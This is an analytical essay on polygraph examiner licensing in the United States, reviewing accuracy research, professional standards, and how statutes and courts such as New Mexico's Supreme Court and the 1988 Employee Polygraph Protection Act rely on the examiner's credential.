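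The 2022 and 2023 standards share an accuracy rule whose three numerical minimums match those of 2012. Newer guidance builds on the standards. For example, the American Polygraph Association's *APA Model Policy for Relationship Polygraph Testing* (2025), which covers disputes between spouses and other family members, directs examiners to follow the standards.

ASTM's parallel set of standards has largely lapsed. Its *Subcommittee E52.05 on Psychophysiological Detection of Deception (PDD)* page shows that it withdrew its guides to examination practice, screening and paired testing in 2026. It had already withdrawn its *Standard Guide for Instrumentation, Sensors and Operating Software* in January 2025 under a rule that committees must update standards within eight years. The same deadline probably explains the 2026 withdrawals, since those three guides dated from 2017, so the withdrawals don't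 indicate whether ASTM doubts the polygraph.

ASTM's *Standard Practices for Interpretation of Psychophysiological Detection of Deception (Polygraph) Data*, still listed as active in March 2026, defines acceptable scoring methods as those that researchers have published and later studies have confirmed. The Association's own standards are now the main guide to most parts of an examination other than chart interpretation.

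### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

Standardization gives scorers fewer choices. If two scorers compare the same pairs of questions, measure the same features and apply the same cutoffs, they will usually reach the same verdict. In the 2011 survey, scorers who reached definite verdicts agreed about 90 percent of the time. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.64.

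Consistent scoring can improve accuracy when errors come from careless or inconsistent scoring. The American Polygraph Association says that reliability influences the upper limit of validity. But consistent scoring cannot correct a chart on which a truthful person reacted more strongly to the relevant questions.

Two studies of the Air Force test show that agreement between examiners can reveal little about accuracy. In one, three examiners employed by the Iraqi government scored 22 examinations from a US Defense Department archive. They agreed whenever they reached definite verdicts, but only 52 percent of their definite verdicts on truthful people were right (12 correct and 11 wrong). Another 10 results for truthful people were inconclusive.

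In the other study, three different examiners scored the same 22 examinations with the Empirical Scoring System. Their definite verdicts also agreed completely, but this time those on truthful people were right 78 percent of the time. The new scoring rules, the new scorers or both changed the accuracy without changing the level of agreement.

Rescoring old charts also adds less evidence than it seems to. Five of the survey's studies used the same 100 examinations, which supplied 5,750 of its 11,737 scored results. These studies show fairly well that different people can apply the scoring rules similarly, but cannot show whether a new group of liars and truthful people would react as those 100 did.

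## What independent reviews found about accuracy

Much of the evidence behind the American Polygraph Association's list of validated techniques came from members of the committee that drew up the list. Outside researchers have also assessed the polygraph, most thoroughly in two reviews for the federal government in 1983 and 2003. Both reviews found that tests about a specific incident do better than chance, but found no good evidence that the polygraph works for screening employees.

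### The 1983 congressional review

In February 1983 a House committee asked Congress's research agency to evaluate the science of polygraph testing. Federal agencies were giving about 23,000 examinations a year, more than three times as many as in 1973. By October the Reagan administration had expanded its polygraph policy to let agencies screen employees with access to highly classified information and deny that access to anyone who refused the test.

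The Office of Technology Assessment published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* in 1983. Its advisers included the president of John Reid's firm and David Lykken, a psychologist and prominent critic of the comparison question test. The review covered 24 studies of that test, ten of them field studies of real criminal cases and fourteen simulations, mostly in laboratories. The final chapter, *Conclusions*, gives these averages and ranges.

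| Outcome | Field studies: average (range) | Simulations: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Liars judged deceptive | 86.3% (70.6–98.6%) | 63.7% (35.4–100%) |
| Liars judged truthful | 10.2% (0–29.4%) | 10.4% (0–28.7%) |
| Truthful people judged truthful | 76.0% (12.5–94.1%) | 57.9% (32–91%) |
| Truthful people judged deceptive | 19.1% (0–75%) | 14.1% (2–50.7%) |

The polygraph appears to perform much better in the field than in simulations, mostly because fewer field results are inconclusive. On these averages, examiners in the simulations reached no verdict on about 26 percent of liars and 28 percent of truthful people, compared with roughly 4 and 5 percent in the field. When they reached a verdict, they correctly classified 86 percent of liars and 80 percent of truthful people in the simulations, and 89 and 80 percent in the field.

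The range of results across studies is more troubling than the averages. In one field study, examiners correctly cleared only one truthful person in eight. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that no single figure could describe the polygraph's accuracy. It attributed part of the variation to differences in research design, and perhaps more to differences in examiners, examinees, questions and testing conditions.

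The Office found only four studies relevant to security screening, and none had tested the uses the administration was proposing. One measured reliability, meaning how consistently examiners read charts. Another tested students with questions unrelated to national security. The CIA said it had classified research supporting its tests, but the Office did not review it.

The National Security Agency, which gave almost half of all federal examinations, defended the polygraph differently. It told the Office that it mainly wanted the information people gave in the interviews before and after the recording, and that it did not use the polygraph to classify people as truthful or deceptive, as criminal investigators did. This argument supports the interviews more than the charts. The Office concluded that the available research did not establish the polygraph's validity for personnel screening.

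### The 2003 National Research Council report

Twenty years later, a National Research Council committee found many more studies, 194 in all, but only 57 both met its minimum standards and gave usable figures on accuracy. The committee judged that few of the 57 were of the quality that the main federal science agencies normally require before they fund a study.

The National Research Council committee measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen liar's charts look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's. This index runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. The committee reported a median of 0.86 for 52 sets of laboratory data, covering 3,099 examinations, and 0.89 for seven sets of field data, covering 582 examinations. The percentage of correct verdicts also depends on the cutoff score and on what share of examinees are lying, so these figures don't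 mean that 86 or 89 percent of verdicts were correct.

Among studies in which examiners wrongly accused about 10 percent of truthful people, the share of liars they caught again varied widely, from 43 to 100 percent. The committee found little in the studies' size, quality, funding or test formats to explain the variation. Newer studies reported no better accuracy than older ones and, if anything, slightly worse.

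The committee thought that real accuracy was almost certainly lower than these studies suggested. It mainly compared polygraphs to new medical tests, which often perform worse in ordinary clinics than in early trials. Early trials tend to use clear-cut cases, well-maintained equipment and expert staff, and polygraph experiments have similar advantages. In field studies, a failed test can also produce the confession that later confirms the result. The committee was less sure how higher stakes affect accuracy, since guilty and innocent suspects may both be afraid.

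The committee found that tests about specific incidents do better than chance, but it limited this finding to examinees with no training in beating the tests and did not extend it to screening. A screening question such as "Have you ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person?" covers years of behavior, and honest employees may not know whether some minor lapse counts.

There was little research on screening. The only study of a real program covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. Its accuracy index was 0.81, in the bottom quarter of the committee's figures, and the examiners relied on their impressions instead of a scoring system. In one simulated screening experiment, examiners failed to identify 66 percent of the guilty participants as deceptive.

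The Department of Defense's own polygraph institute got a better result when it tested a format that the Department of Energy used to look for spies and saboteurs. Examiners caught about 85 percent of liars and cleared about 78 percent of truthful people. But the design favored the test. The researchers had told the liars to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them, so when a truthful person failed and did not confess, the examiner knew the verdict was wrong and could look for another cause of the reactions. If the examiner found one, the researchers sometimes dropped that person from the study, but nobody looked for reasons to drop the liars whom examiners had caught.

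Several screening studies also found that examiners could tell who was lying but not which answer was the lie. Examiners use the charts to decide what to ask about afterward, so this can lead them to the wrong topic. An employee who has passed secrets to a foreign government might react to a question about handling documents, admit to leaving a safe unlocked, and leave with the espionage undetected.

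### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Something very rare is hard to detect, even with a good test. To show this, the National Research Council imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it expected of real screening tests, and calculated the results for two cutoffs.

| Result | Sensitive cutoff: spies | Sensitive cutoff: loyal employees | Strict cutoff: spies | Strict cutoff: loyal employees |
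|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 39 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8 | 9,951 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10 | 9,990 |

With the sensitive cutoff, the test catches eight of the ten spies but also fails 1,598 loyal employees, about 200 for each spy caught. The agency would have to use other means to investigate all 1,606 people who failed, and it would still have two spies who had passed.

With the strict cutoff, 41 people fail, few enough to investigate. But eight spies pass, and the agency may trust them more than it did before the test.

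The strict cutoff gives the right result for 9,953 of 10,000 people, or 99.5 percent. An agency that passed everybody without a test would be right about 9,990 of them, or 99.9 percent, but would miss all 10 spies. A single accuracy percentage can therefore be almost meaningless for screening.

The Office of Technology Assessment had made the same point in 1983, using an example of one guilty person among 1,000 employees. A test that was right 95 percent of the time would fail about 50 innocent people along with the guilty one. Criminal investigations usually avoid this problem because the police have already narrowed the list of suspects. If half the people tested are guilty, most of those who fail a reasonably accurate test will be guilty.

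Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can usually give patients who screen positive a more accurate test, and no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees, and that a failed test should at most prompt an investigation.

The committee thought that screening probably deterred some misconduct and produced admissions, because people believed in the test. That belief could also do harm if it led an agency to relax its other security checks. Anything that makes the polygraph look more scientific, including an examiner's license, could plausibly increase both the benefits and the harm.

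### Research by agencies that use the test

The committee also worried about who controlled the research. The Defense Department's polygraph institute sponsored studies of the polygraph while it trained examiners and developed new uses for the test. The committee called this an obvious conflict of interest, since such a sponsor would prefer to find that the polygraph works.

The committee had also heard more serious allegations, most of them about the early 1990s. According to these reports, researchers had lost their positions, and agencies had stopped them from presenting their work or had withdrawn awkward findings. The committee did not investigate the allegations, but thought them numerous and credible enough to mention. It added that the institute had since adopted better scientific controls.

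Two agencies did not give the committee unclassified studies it had asked for. Officials also told the committee that secret research existed on countermeasures, the tricks people use to beat the test. Several committee members and staff obtained security clearances to read it, but officials then told them that no completed studies existed at that level of secrecy.

The committee found no systematic difference in accuracy between studies by polygraph-related agencies and studies by more independent researchers, which counts against a strong bias. However, its classification of the studies was crude, and it could compare only the studies it was able to find. If an agency had withheld its worst results, its remaining studies might report accuracy similar to that of the other studies.

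The committee recommended assigning a substantial part of future research to organizations that do not train examiners and are not committed to any particular technique.

### Later reviews and the case for the polygraph

The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar, longtime critics of the comparison question test, responded in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) to proponents who put the test's accuracy at 90 percent or better. They concluded that the quality of the research had changed little since 2003 and that the Council's main findings still stood.

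One good argument from polygraph researchers is that critics hold the polygraph to a higher standard than other imperfect tests. Philip Crewson compared accuracy figures from 198 studies of polygraph, medical and psychological tests. He wrote the report for the Defense Department's polygraph institute, and the American Polygraph Association (2003) later published it in its journal. In 37 field studies of specific incidents, the polygraph averaged 88 percent, excluding inconclusive results. Medical tests, mostly scans, averaged 86 percent when doctors already suspected a disease, and psychological tests averaged 70 percent.

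Crewson did not judge the quality of the studies, and he warned that the comparison could not show whether the polygraph is accurate. If confessions have inflated the polygraph figures, the comparison overstates the polygraph's accuracy.

His screening figures also support the Council's conclusion. In the two field studies he found, polygraph screening caught 59 percent of deceptive people and cleared 90 percent of truthful ones. At those rates, screening the 10,000 employees in the Council's example would catch about six spies and fail 999 loyal employees.

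The meta-analysis by Charles Honts and his coauthors, which linked motivation to better accuracy, is a stronger challenge to the Council's view of tests about specific incidents. The Council had seen two earlier analyses with similar findings but thought them too limited to settle the matter. Any accuracy gained from motivation would not solve the problem with screening, because even a considerably more accurate test would fail many loyal employees for each spy it caught.

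### Whether experience or training improves accuracy

Reviews of the polygraph mostly report accuracy averaged across examiners. A licensing board could reasonably reply that poor examiners lower the average and that licensing keeps them out of the profession. If so, examiners with more training or experience should make fewer mistakes.

The best-known evidence for this comes from Reid's own firm. Horvath and Reid (1971), in *The Reliability of Polygraph Examiner Diagnosis of Truth and Deception*, gave ten of the firm's examiners the charts of 40 people, half of them guilty. Seven of the examiners had more than a year of experience, and three were interns who had been testing people for four to six months. The experienced examiners were right 91.4 percent of the time and the interns 79.1 percent. The interns also wrongly accused innocent people more than twice as often, in about 17 percent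 of their judgments compared with 6 percent. (The Office of Technology Assessment gave the interns' average as 77.5 percent, which was actually the score of one intern.)

This is a sizable gap, but it is based on only three interns and seven experienced examiners. One intern scored 90 percent, as well as or better than three of the experienced examiners, while the other two scored 70 and 77.5 percent. Horvath had conducted all the original examinations, and confessions had confirmed every case. He and Reid also left out the charts they considered too easy, which made the task harder but meant that they chose the material for a test of their own method.

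Horvath (1974), in *The Accuracy and Reliability of Police Polygraphic ("Lie Detector") Examiners' Judgments*, did not find the same advantage for experienced police examiners. He had ten examiners read the charts of 112 people from a state police department's files. The five with more than three years of experience were not significantly more accurate or more confident than the five with less. Overall, the examiners agreed closely with each other but were right only 63.1 percent of the time.

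For half of those 112 people, nobody had confessed, and "right" meant only that the reader agreed with the original examiner. The unconfirmed cases don't explain the low score, because accuracy was about 64 percent on the confirmed ones. Horvath pointed out that Reid's staff had more initial training and education than most police examiners. Better training might explain why they did so much better in the 1971 study. But the two groups read different charts, which Horvath had selected in different ways, so the studies can't show how much of the gap was due to training.

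*Reliability of Chart Interpretation and Sources of Errors in Polygraph Examinations* (Raskin, 1976) comes closest to comparing examiners by credentials. David Raskin, a psychologist who also worked as an examiner, sent the charts of 16 people to 25 examiners from at least six schools. Examiners with at least a year of experience were right in 91.7 percent of their definite verdicts, compared with 89.3 percent for those with less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

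The examiners' schools seemed to matter more. The ten examiners who had attended Cleve Backster's school or the Army's, both of which emphasized numerical scoring, were right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 86.9 percent for the other 15. The seven examiners who scored the charts numerically were right 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.5 percent for those who had trained in numerical scoring but did not use it. This is fairly good evidence that a disciplined scoring method helps, and it supports the Association's attention to scoring rules.

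The study is weaker evidence for choosing one school's diploma over another's. All 16 tests used the federal version of Backster's format, so graduates of Backster's school and the Army's may simply have been reading the kind of chart they knew best. The examiners also chose whether to score numerically, and the more careful ones may have been more likely to do so.

The sample also made high scores easy to get, because 12 of the 16 people were guilty. An examiner who called everyone deceptive would have been right 75 percent of the time. Together, the 25 examiners called innocent people deceptive in 20 of 100 judgments, but called guilty people truthful in only 13 of 300.

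*Effects of Polygraph Chart Interpreter Experience on Psychophysiological Detection of Deception* (Elaad and Kleiner, 1990) found no difference in overall accuracy between experienced chart readers and trainees. Experience helped only with the breathing record.

The studies provide little evidence that years of practice improve chart reading much after the first few months. Most were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, however, and all of them tested only chart reading. An experienced examiner may still be better at explaining the test, choosing comparison questions or calming a frightened person.

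None of the studies compared licensed with unlicensed examiners. The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter on what affects accuracy covers examiners' experience and training, but it cites no such comparison either. The Office concluded that the available data could not show whether the type of training affects results.

### When examiners know who is suspected

Examiners in real cases know much more than the charts show, and they seem to use that knowledge. For *An Evaluation of Polygraph Techniques Currently Practiced by Law Enforcement*, Raskin and Barland (1976) rejudged the charts from 419 criminal cases in the files of police agencies and private firms, nearly always before seeing the original verdict. The original examiners had judged 151 people truthful. Using only the charts, Raskin and Barland judged 40 of those people truthful and 34 deceptive, and found the results for the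 other 77 inconclusive.

The original examiners may have been right about many of them, since a solid alibi is better evidence than an ambiguous chart. Or they may have used a more lenient cutoff. But if they relied on their own sense of who was honest, that is concerning. In *Polygraph Examiners Unable To Discriminate* (2019), published in the American Polygraph Association's journal, 83 practicing examiners judged confessions by young prisoners, half of them true and half false. They believed 61.8 percent of the true confessions and 52 percent of the false ones, so they were right about 55 percent of the time.

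Outside information can also be wrong. In 1986 the CBS program *60 Minutes* separately asked three polygraph firms to investigate a fictitious theft of a camera and lens from the office of a photography magazine. Each examiner was told that one of four employees must have been the thief and that it might have been a particular employee, a different one for each examiner. All three found the Employee named to them deceptive, cleared the others and expressed complete confidence in the result. Ruscio (2005), in *Exploring Controversies in the Art and Science of Polygraph Testing*, quotes this account from Ben-Shakhar.

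If each examiner had picked one of the four at random, the chance of all three picking the person named to them would have been 1 in 64, so the suggestion probably influenced them. But this was a television test, not a controlled experiment. The examiners believed that someone in the group was guilty, which put pressure on them to find a culprit, and three examiners are too few to show how often such errors happen. Elaad, Ginton and Ben-Shakhar's experiment with 28 real examinations found no such effect on final verdicts.

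The demonstration shows a kind of error that licensing requirements are unlikely to detect. An examiner could have a clean record, a diploma from an accredited program and a good command of the scoring rules, and still pick the suspect the client expected. A licensing board could check for this by sending examiners test cases with misleading background information, but Alabama's law, for example, doesn't require it to.

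### How the reviews and the credentials affected each other

The House Committee on Government Operations concluded in 1965 and again in 1976 that there was not enough evidence to establish the polygraph's validity. States continued to license examiners during this period.

| Period | Reviews of the evidence | Licenses and standards |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–1965 | House committee finds the evidence inadequate (1965) | First five states license examiners |
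| 1966–1977 | House committee reaches the same conclusion again (1976) | Licensing states reach 21 |
| 1983–1984 | Office of Technology Assessment's review (1983) | Licensing states reach 28 |
| 2003–2012 | National Research Council's report (2003) | American Polygraph Association adopts its rule on validated techniques (2007), in force from 2012 |
| 2019–2020 | Iacono and Ben-Shakhar's update (2019) | Licensing states reportedly down to 25 |

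Most of the licensing laws were passed before either of the two large reviews, so the legislators who passed them could not have relied on the reviews. They could have known about the House committee's doubts, but doubt could also be a reason to license, as it was for the Illinois Supreme Court. The later fall from 28 states to 25 is too small and too slow to attribute to the reviews without other evidence.

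Congress wanted the 1983 review because the administration planned to test more federal employees, and the Council's 2003 review was mainly meant to assess security screening. Neither was meant to find out whether a state license made examiners more accurate.

The Association's standards are more likely to have been a response to the Council's criticism of the research. It adopted its rule on validated techniques four years after that criticism, and the rule calls for the kind of published accuracy studies the Council wanted. The Association's 2011 research standards also require researchers to disclose financial interests. However, the Association may have had other reasons, such as pressure from courts and clients.

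The Association departed from the Council's advice on two points. It sets its lowest accuracy requirement for screening, the use for which the Council had found the least evidence, and much of the research supporting its list still came from within the profession.

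## How statutes, courts and agencies rely on the credential

A state that licenses polygraph examiners decides who may practice there. Other lawmakers, judges and officials have since used the license in other decisions, such as whether an employer may give a test or whether a jury may hear the result. Those decisions depend partly on how often the test is right, which a license doesn't show.

### The 1988 ban on most employers' tests

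In the late 1970s, about a fifth of major American corporations and half of retail companies gave polygraph tests to employees or job applicants, according to a survey that Zafran and Stickle cite. A typical test cost $25 to $50. Congress stopped most of this testing with the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (GovInfo, 1988), which it passed in June of that year and which took effect six months later.

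The Labor Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1991), bar private employers from requiring, requesting or even suggesting a lie detector test, asking about the results of one, or punishing a worker for refusing. Employers also may not leave a polygraph in an interrogation room to frighten an employee into confessing. Voice stress analysis counts as a lie detector test, but a written honesty questionnaire does not.

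Private employers may still use the polygraph, but no other lie detector, in a few situations. A company investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, may ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to the missing property and the company has reasonable grounds to suspect them. Some security firms may test applicants for jobs such as guard or armored car driver. Companies that handle controlled drugs have a separate exemption.

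These exemptions apply only if the examiner has a valid license, "if required by the State" where the test takes place, and carries a $50,000 bond or equivalent insurance. An employer who uses an unqualified examiner loses the exemption and risks a civil penalty. A store investigating a theft therefore has a good reason to ask for the examiner's license, although the license is little help in deciding whether to believe the examiner's conclusion about a cashier.

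In a state without licensing, the bond or insurance is the only qualification the federal rule requires. The rule sets no minimum for education, training or supervised practice, so someone with a polygraph and a bond but no training or experience could lawfully test an employee. An insurer might ask about training before selling coverage, but the rule doesn't require it to. The federal bond is ten times Alabama's and gives an injured employee some money to claim, though perhaps not enough. Before the Act, a former employee in Florida won $250,000 in a case that accused a polygraph company of negligence.

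The wording also makes a national protection depend on state legislatures. When a state stops licensing examiners, as Texas later did, the federal license requirement no longer applies there.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act's rules on examiners' conduct apply in every state. An examiner may give no more than five tests a day, must put any conclusions in writing and may not recommend whether to employ the person tested. The conclusions must rest solely on the test results. This rule is sensible, but an examiner who knows whom the employer suspects may find it hard to follow, and compliance is hard to check.

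States may add stricter rules than the federal ones. The West Virginia Division of Labor's *Polygraph Examiner* page describes a law that licenses examiners and stops most employers from requiring tests outside a criminal investigation. The state exempts drug companies, but federal rules still bar them from testing current employees at random.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act does not cover federal, state or local governments as employers. In a state without licensing, an applicant to a private guard company has a federal right to written notice, a bonded examiner and a session of at least 90 minutes, but the Act gives none of these rights to an applicant to the local police department.

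### Federal examiners and the Pentagon's new tests

The Department of Energy bases its training requirements for polygraph examiners on a school rather than a state license. Its *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) require security evaluations for applicants to certain high-risk positions, and again every five years for people who hold them. The examiners who give the polygraph tests must complete the thirteen-week course and 40 hours of yearly training described earlier.

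That requirement is still in force, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Counterintelligence Evaluation Program* listed the training section in July 2026. In February 2026 the section (Code of Federal Regulations, 2006) still used the federal school's old name, the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute. This probably makes no practical difference, since everyone involved knows which school it means.

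In 2003 the National Research Council reported that the Department's examiners practiced testing and scoring under experienced instructors, and that every federal examiner served an internship of at least six months under a certified examiner. This was more than most states required. The Council still concluded in the same report that polygraph screening was too inaccurate to rely on, so it evidently did not think thorough training solved the problem.

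The Department's regulations also limit how it may use a result that shows a "significant response" to a question. Unlike a training requirement, such a limit can protect a truthful employee when a well-trained examiner reaches the wrong verdict.

Federal use of the polygraph has been growing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* (2025) reported plans to randomly test scores of people at the Pentagon, including many top officials. Everyone in the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff, including contractors, would also have to sign a nondisclosure agreement. By September 2026, the department had tested widely in search of a leaker. Schneid (2026), in *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed*, saw the tests as a sign of how far the department would go to stop unauthorized disclosures.

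According to the Associated Press story *Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation*, the Pentagon announced wider polygraph testing of defense personnel who had access to leaked information in a 1999 report. The story quotes George Maschke, a former Army interrogator who failed an FBI polygraph test and founded a website opposed to the practice. He believes agencies use the tests to scare people out of talking to reporters.

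If Maschke is right, the tests could serve their purpose even if they are inaccurate, as long as employees believe they work. An impressive credential might strengthen that belief. Truthful employees who fail would still be harmed. Random testing is also a form of screening, the use with the weakest evidence.

### Alabama and New Mexico in court

The Alabama Code's *Admissibility of Results as Evidence* (1971), part of the state's original polygraph licensing act, provides that nothing in the act permits polygraph results as evidence in court. This stops a lawyer from arguing that the state must trust the test because it licenses examiners, but it does not itself ban the results.

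The Alabama Polygraph Examiners Board is similarly cautious in describing its role. Its mission statement refers to people "purporting to be able to detect deception" and to protecting the public from those who are untrained, unlicensed or unscrupulous. A license on these terms helps guard against bad examiners but implies little about how good a licensed examiner is.

New Mexico began licensing examiners in 1963, but its courts went on rejecting their results for more than a decade. According to *State of New Mexico v. Jacoby Stevens* (Yohalem, 2025), the state's Supreme Court excluded a polygraph result in 1961 even though both sides had agreed to the test. In 1974 it still refused to allow results when one side objected at trial. A year later it decided to allow them, provided the court heard evidence of the examiner's expertise and the test's reliability. Licensing had been in place for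 twelve years by then, so it had not been enough to persuade the judges.

In 1983 the New Mexico Supreme Court adopted a special rule of evidence because of what it called "complaints and serious problems" with polygraph testimony. It warned that it might exclude such testimony if the rule did not help. The current version, *Rule 11-707* of the New Mexico Rules of Evidence, requires the examiner to have a current license and at least five years' experience or equivalent academic training. The examiner must ask at least two relevant questions, run at least three charts, score them numerically and record the whole session.

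Anyone who wants to use a result must also disclose every other polygraph test the person took in the matter. Without this rule, a defense lawyer could show the jury a pass and leave out the failures. If a guilty defendant has a 10 percent chance of passing each test and the results are independent, the chance of passing at least one of five tests is 41 percent.

### How a license became evidence of reliability

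The rule faced its main challenge in 2004, when defendants in several criminal cases wanted to present polygraph results and prosecutors argued that the science was too weak. The state's Supreme Court sent the question to a trial judge, who held a seven-day hearing and sided with the prosecutors. The judge found that the only standards for giving the test were in the evidence rule, and that they were insufficient. The judge counted 27 other states, plus the District of Columbia, that excluded polygraph evidence for all purposes.

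Minzner (2004) disagreed, writing for a unanimous New Mexico Supreme Court in *Lee v. Martinez*. Under New Mexico's test for scientific evidence, courts consider whether researchers can test a technique and have published on it, how often it errs, whether other scientists accept it and whether standards govern its use. Minzner found that the state license, the experience requirement and the American Polygraph Association's standards of practice together satisfied the last factor.

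To get a license at that time, a person had to be 18, have a high school diploma and a clean record, and have graduated from an approved course. Newcomers also had to complete a probationary period and pass an examination. The Association's standards covered matters such as calibrating the instrument, explaining the questions and scoring the charts numerically.

The court had to decide whether the test was reliable enough for a jury, and these requirements are relevant to that question. A trained examiner who follows a protocol is less likely to improvise, and another expert can check the work. But none of the requirements establishes how often the examiner is right, so Minzner went too far in suggesting that the Association's standards ensure the utmost accuracy.

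Besides the license, Minzner relied on the National Research Council's accuracy figures and on testimony that compared the polygraph with medical scans. She left remaining doubts to cross-examination. She also made a fairness argument, that officials who oppose polygraph results in court often use them to decide whom to arrest or prosecute. Defendants have good reason to resent this, though officials may value the test mainly for the admissions it produces.

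Under the ruling, if the examiner qualifies and the test follows the rule, the side presenting the result does not have to prove that polygraph tests are reliable. Judges may still exclude the result for other reasons, such as a risk of confusing the jury, but not because they doubt polygraphs in general.

In 2015, the court replaced the evidence rule's requirement for twenty hours of continuing education with a license requirement. The annotations in Justia's *2021 New Mexico Statutes* (2021) cite a 1994 decision that had already required proof of a license. An examiner from a state without licensing now needs a license from New Mexico or from another state with equal or stricter standards. New Mexico's courts therefore do not have the gap that the 1988 federal law leaves.

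The New Mexico Administrative Code requires applicants for that license to have a diploma from an accredited course that the licensing department has approved. A judge therefore relies on the department, which relies partly on an accreditor. Each could reasonably assume that someone else had counted the examiners' errors, but none of these rules requires anyone to count them.

Professional status can also make it easier to hold a careless examiner responsible in court. A 1988 New Mexico decision listed on Justia held that polygraph examiners must meet a professional standard of care, as in a malpractice case. This standard may not help a truthful person who failed a properly conducted test, because the examiner can reply that any competent colleague would have done the same.

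The 2025 case exposed another limit of the evidence rule. An FBI agent gave a polygraph test to Jacoby Stevens, whose infant stepson had died of head injuries, and concluded that Stevens was being deceptive. The agent then questioned him further, and Stevens changed his account. FBI policy barred the agent from recording the test and barred prosecutors from handing over copies of the charts.

The prosecutors wanted to present only what Stevens had said after the polygraph, not the result. The trial judge excluded his statements because nobody had met the rule's requirements for recording and disclosure. Yohalem, writing for the Court of Appeals, reversed, holding that the requirements apply only when someone offers the result itself at trial. This is a natural reading of the rule, and it means the safeguards do not cover a test that police use to obtain a statement, even if the jury later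 hears the statement.

### United States v. Scheffer

In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the US Supreme Court considered a military rule of evidence that excluded all polygraph results. Air Force investigators had asked Edward Scheffer, an airman working as their informant, for a urine sample. Before the results came back, an Air Force examiner gave him a polygraph test and found no deception when he denied using drugs since joining the service. The urine test then showed methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer said he had not knowingly taken the drug and wanted to present the polygraph result, but the rule excluded it.

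The Supreme Court upheld the rule eight to one. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that scientists did not agree on whether polygraph evidence was reliable, and that the rule did not violate Scheffer's right to present a defense. The result could be excluded even though the examiner worked for the government that was prosecuting Scheffer.

The Court decided that the Constitution allowed the military to exclude polygraph results. The Associated Press summarizes the decision as a ruling that the results are inadmissible in military proceedings, but the military had already excluded them. The decision does not require other courts to exclude polygraph evidence, so New Mexico could keep its rule.

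Four of the eight justices in the majority doubted that a total ban was wise. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for them, pointed out that the government stressed in court that the polygraph was inaccurate while using it extensively for security decisions. Minzner cited Kennedy's opinion when New Mexico declined to adopt its own ban.

### Choosing examiners for probation and police hiring

Minzner noted that most American jurisdictions allow courts to make polygraph tests a condition of probation. Programs that supervise convicted sex offenders are prominent users of these tests. A probation officer usually has no practical way to judge an examiner's skill, so a list of approved examiners is useful. In Colorado, for example, full approval depends on the accredited-school diploma mentioned earlier.

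A list of this kind keeps untrained people from testing probationers, who have very little choice because refusing a required test can itself violate the terms of probation. But a truthful person who fails may face closer supervision, and the probation officer cannot estimate from the examiner's diploma how often this happens.

Police departments face a similar choice when they test job applicants. In a state that licenses examiners, a department can use an official list to find someone who may lawfully give the test. Alabama's board publishes an annual directory of examiners, and West Virginia publishes a list of licensees. In a state without licensing, the department has to rely on private credentials, such as a diploma from an accredited school or membership in the American Polygraph Association.

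Legislators have often given police officers less protection from polygraph testing than other workers. In Zafran and Stickle's 1984 survey, ten of the states that restricted testing by employers exempted law enforcement staff. Courts in California, Illinois and Louisiana had also let departments dismiss or discipline officers who refused a test, treating the refusal as disobedience of a lawful order.

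After a bank robbery, Fort Lauderdale ordered a police officer named Farmer to take a polygraph test and dismissed him when he refused. In 1983, Florida's Supreme Court held that a test too unreliable for a courtroom was also too unreliable to justify dismissing an officer for refusing it. Florida licensed polygraph examiners at the time, but this did not change the court's view of the test.

### Whether licensing makes the test look more valid

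Some direct evidence supports Zafran and Stickle's warning that licensing standards gave the polygraph "a deceiving aura of validity". New Mexico's Supreme Court cited the license in arguing that polygraph results were reliable enough for a jury. Virginia's commerce department had earlier assumed the polygraph was reliable because the state licensed its use.

Licensing examiners does not always lead courts and legislatures to trust the test. Florida's court was not persuaded by the license, Alabama's legislature guarded against that inference, and the Illinois Supreme Court in *Pellicano* defended licensing partly because lie detectors were doubtful. Congress banned most private testing in 1988 even though more than half the states had been licensing examiners. Lawmakers and judges who examine the test closely can evidently separate it from the credential, but an employer or job applicant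 who sees a license on the wall may find that harder.

Zafran and Stickle's own evidence is much weaker. They wrote that "studies indicate" that employers in licensing states were more likely to require the test, but they cited only one page of Wise's "Trial by Machine", a 1984 article in the periodical *Human Rights*. They named no study and did not report how many employers were covered or how large the difference was, so the claim is little more than a lead for further research.

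Even if the pattern was real, there is a simpler explanation than an aura, which is that many of the states without licensing had made it illegal for employers to require the test. Zafran and Stickle's own lists of state laws show how large the difference was between states with and without licensing.

| State law in 1984 | Restricted employers' tests | Did not restrict employers' tests |
|---|---|---|
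| Licensed examiners | 7 states | 21 states |
| Did not license examiners | 15 states | 7 states |

Three-quarters of the licensing states left employers free to require the test, compared with about a third of the others. Employers in licensing states would therefore probably have required it more often even if the license had impressed no one. A fairer comparison would cover only the 28 states in the right-hand column. Better still, researchers could have checked whether testing grew faster in states after they introduced a license than in similar states that did not.

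The main reply to Zafran and Stickle's worry is that untrained examiners would do more harm than a misleading license. Florida Senate committee staff took this view in 1980, when they reviewed the state's license, which would expire by law unless renewed. They rejected voluntary certification because they thought the potential harm was too great to allow tests by someone "without any background qualifications".

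The strength of this reply depends on how much training reduces errors and how much licensing increases testing. In Horvath and Reid's 1971 study, interns wrongly accused innocent people nearly three times as often as experienced examiners did. If licensing improved accuracy that much, the reply would be convincing, because total false accusations would rise only if the number of truthful people tested grew by more than the same factor.

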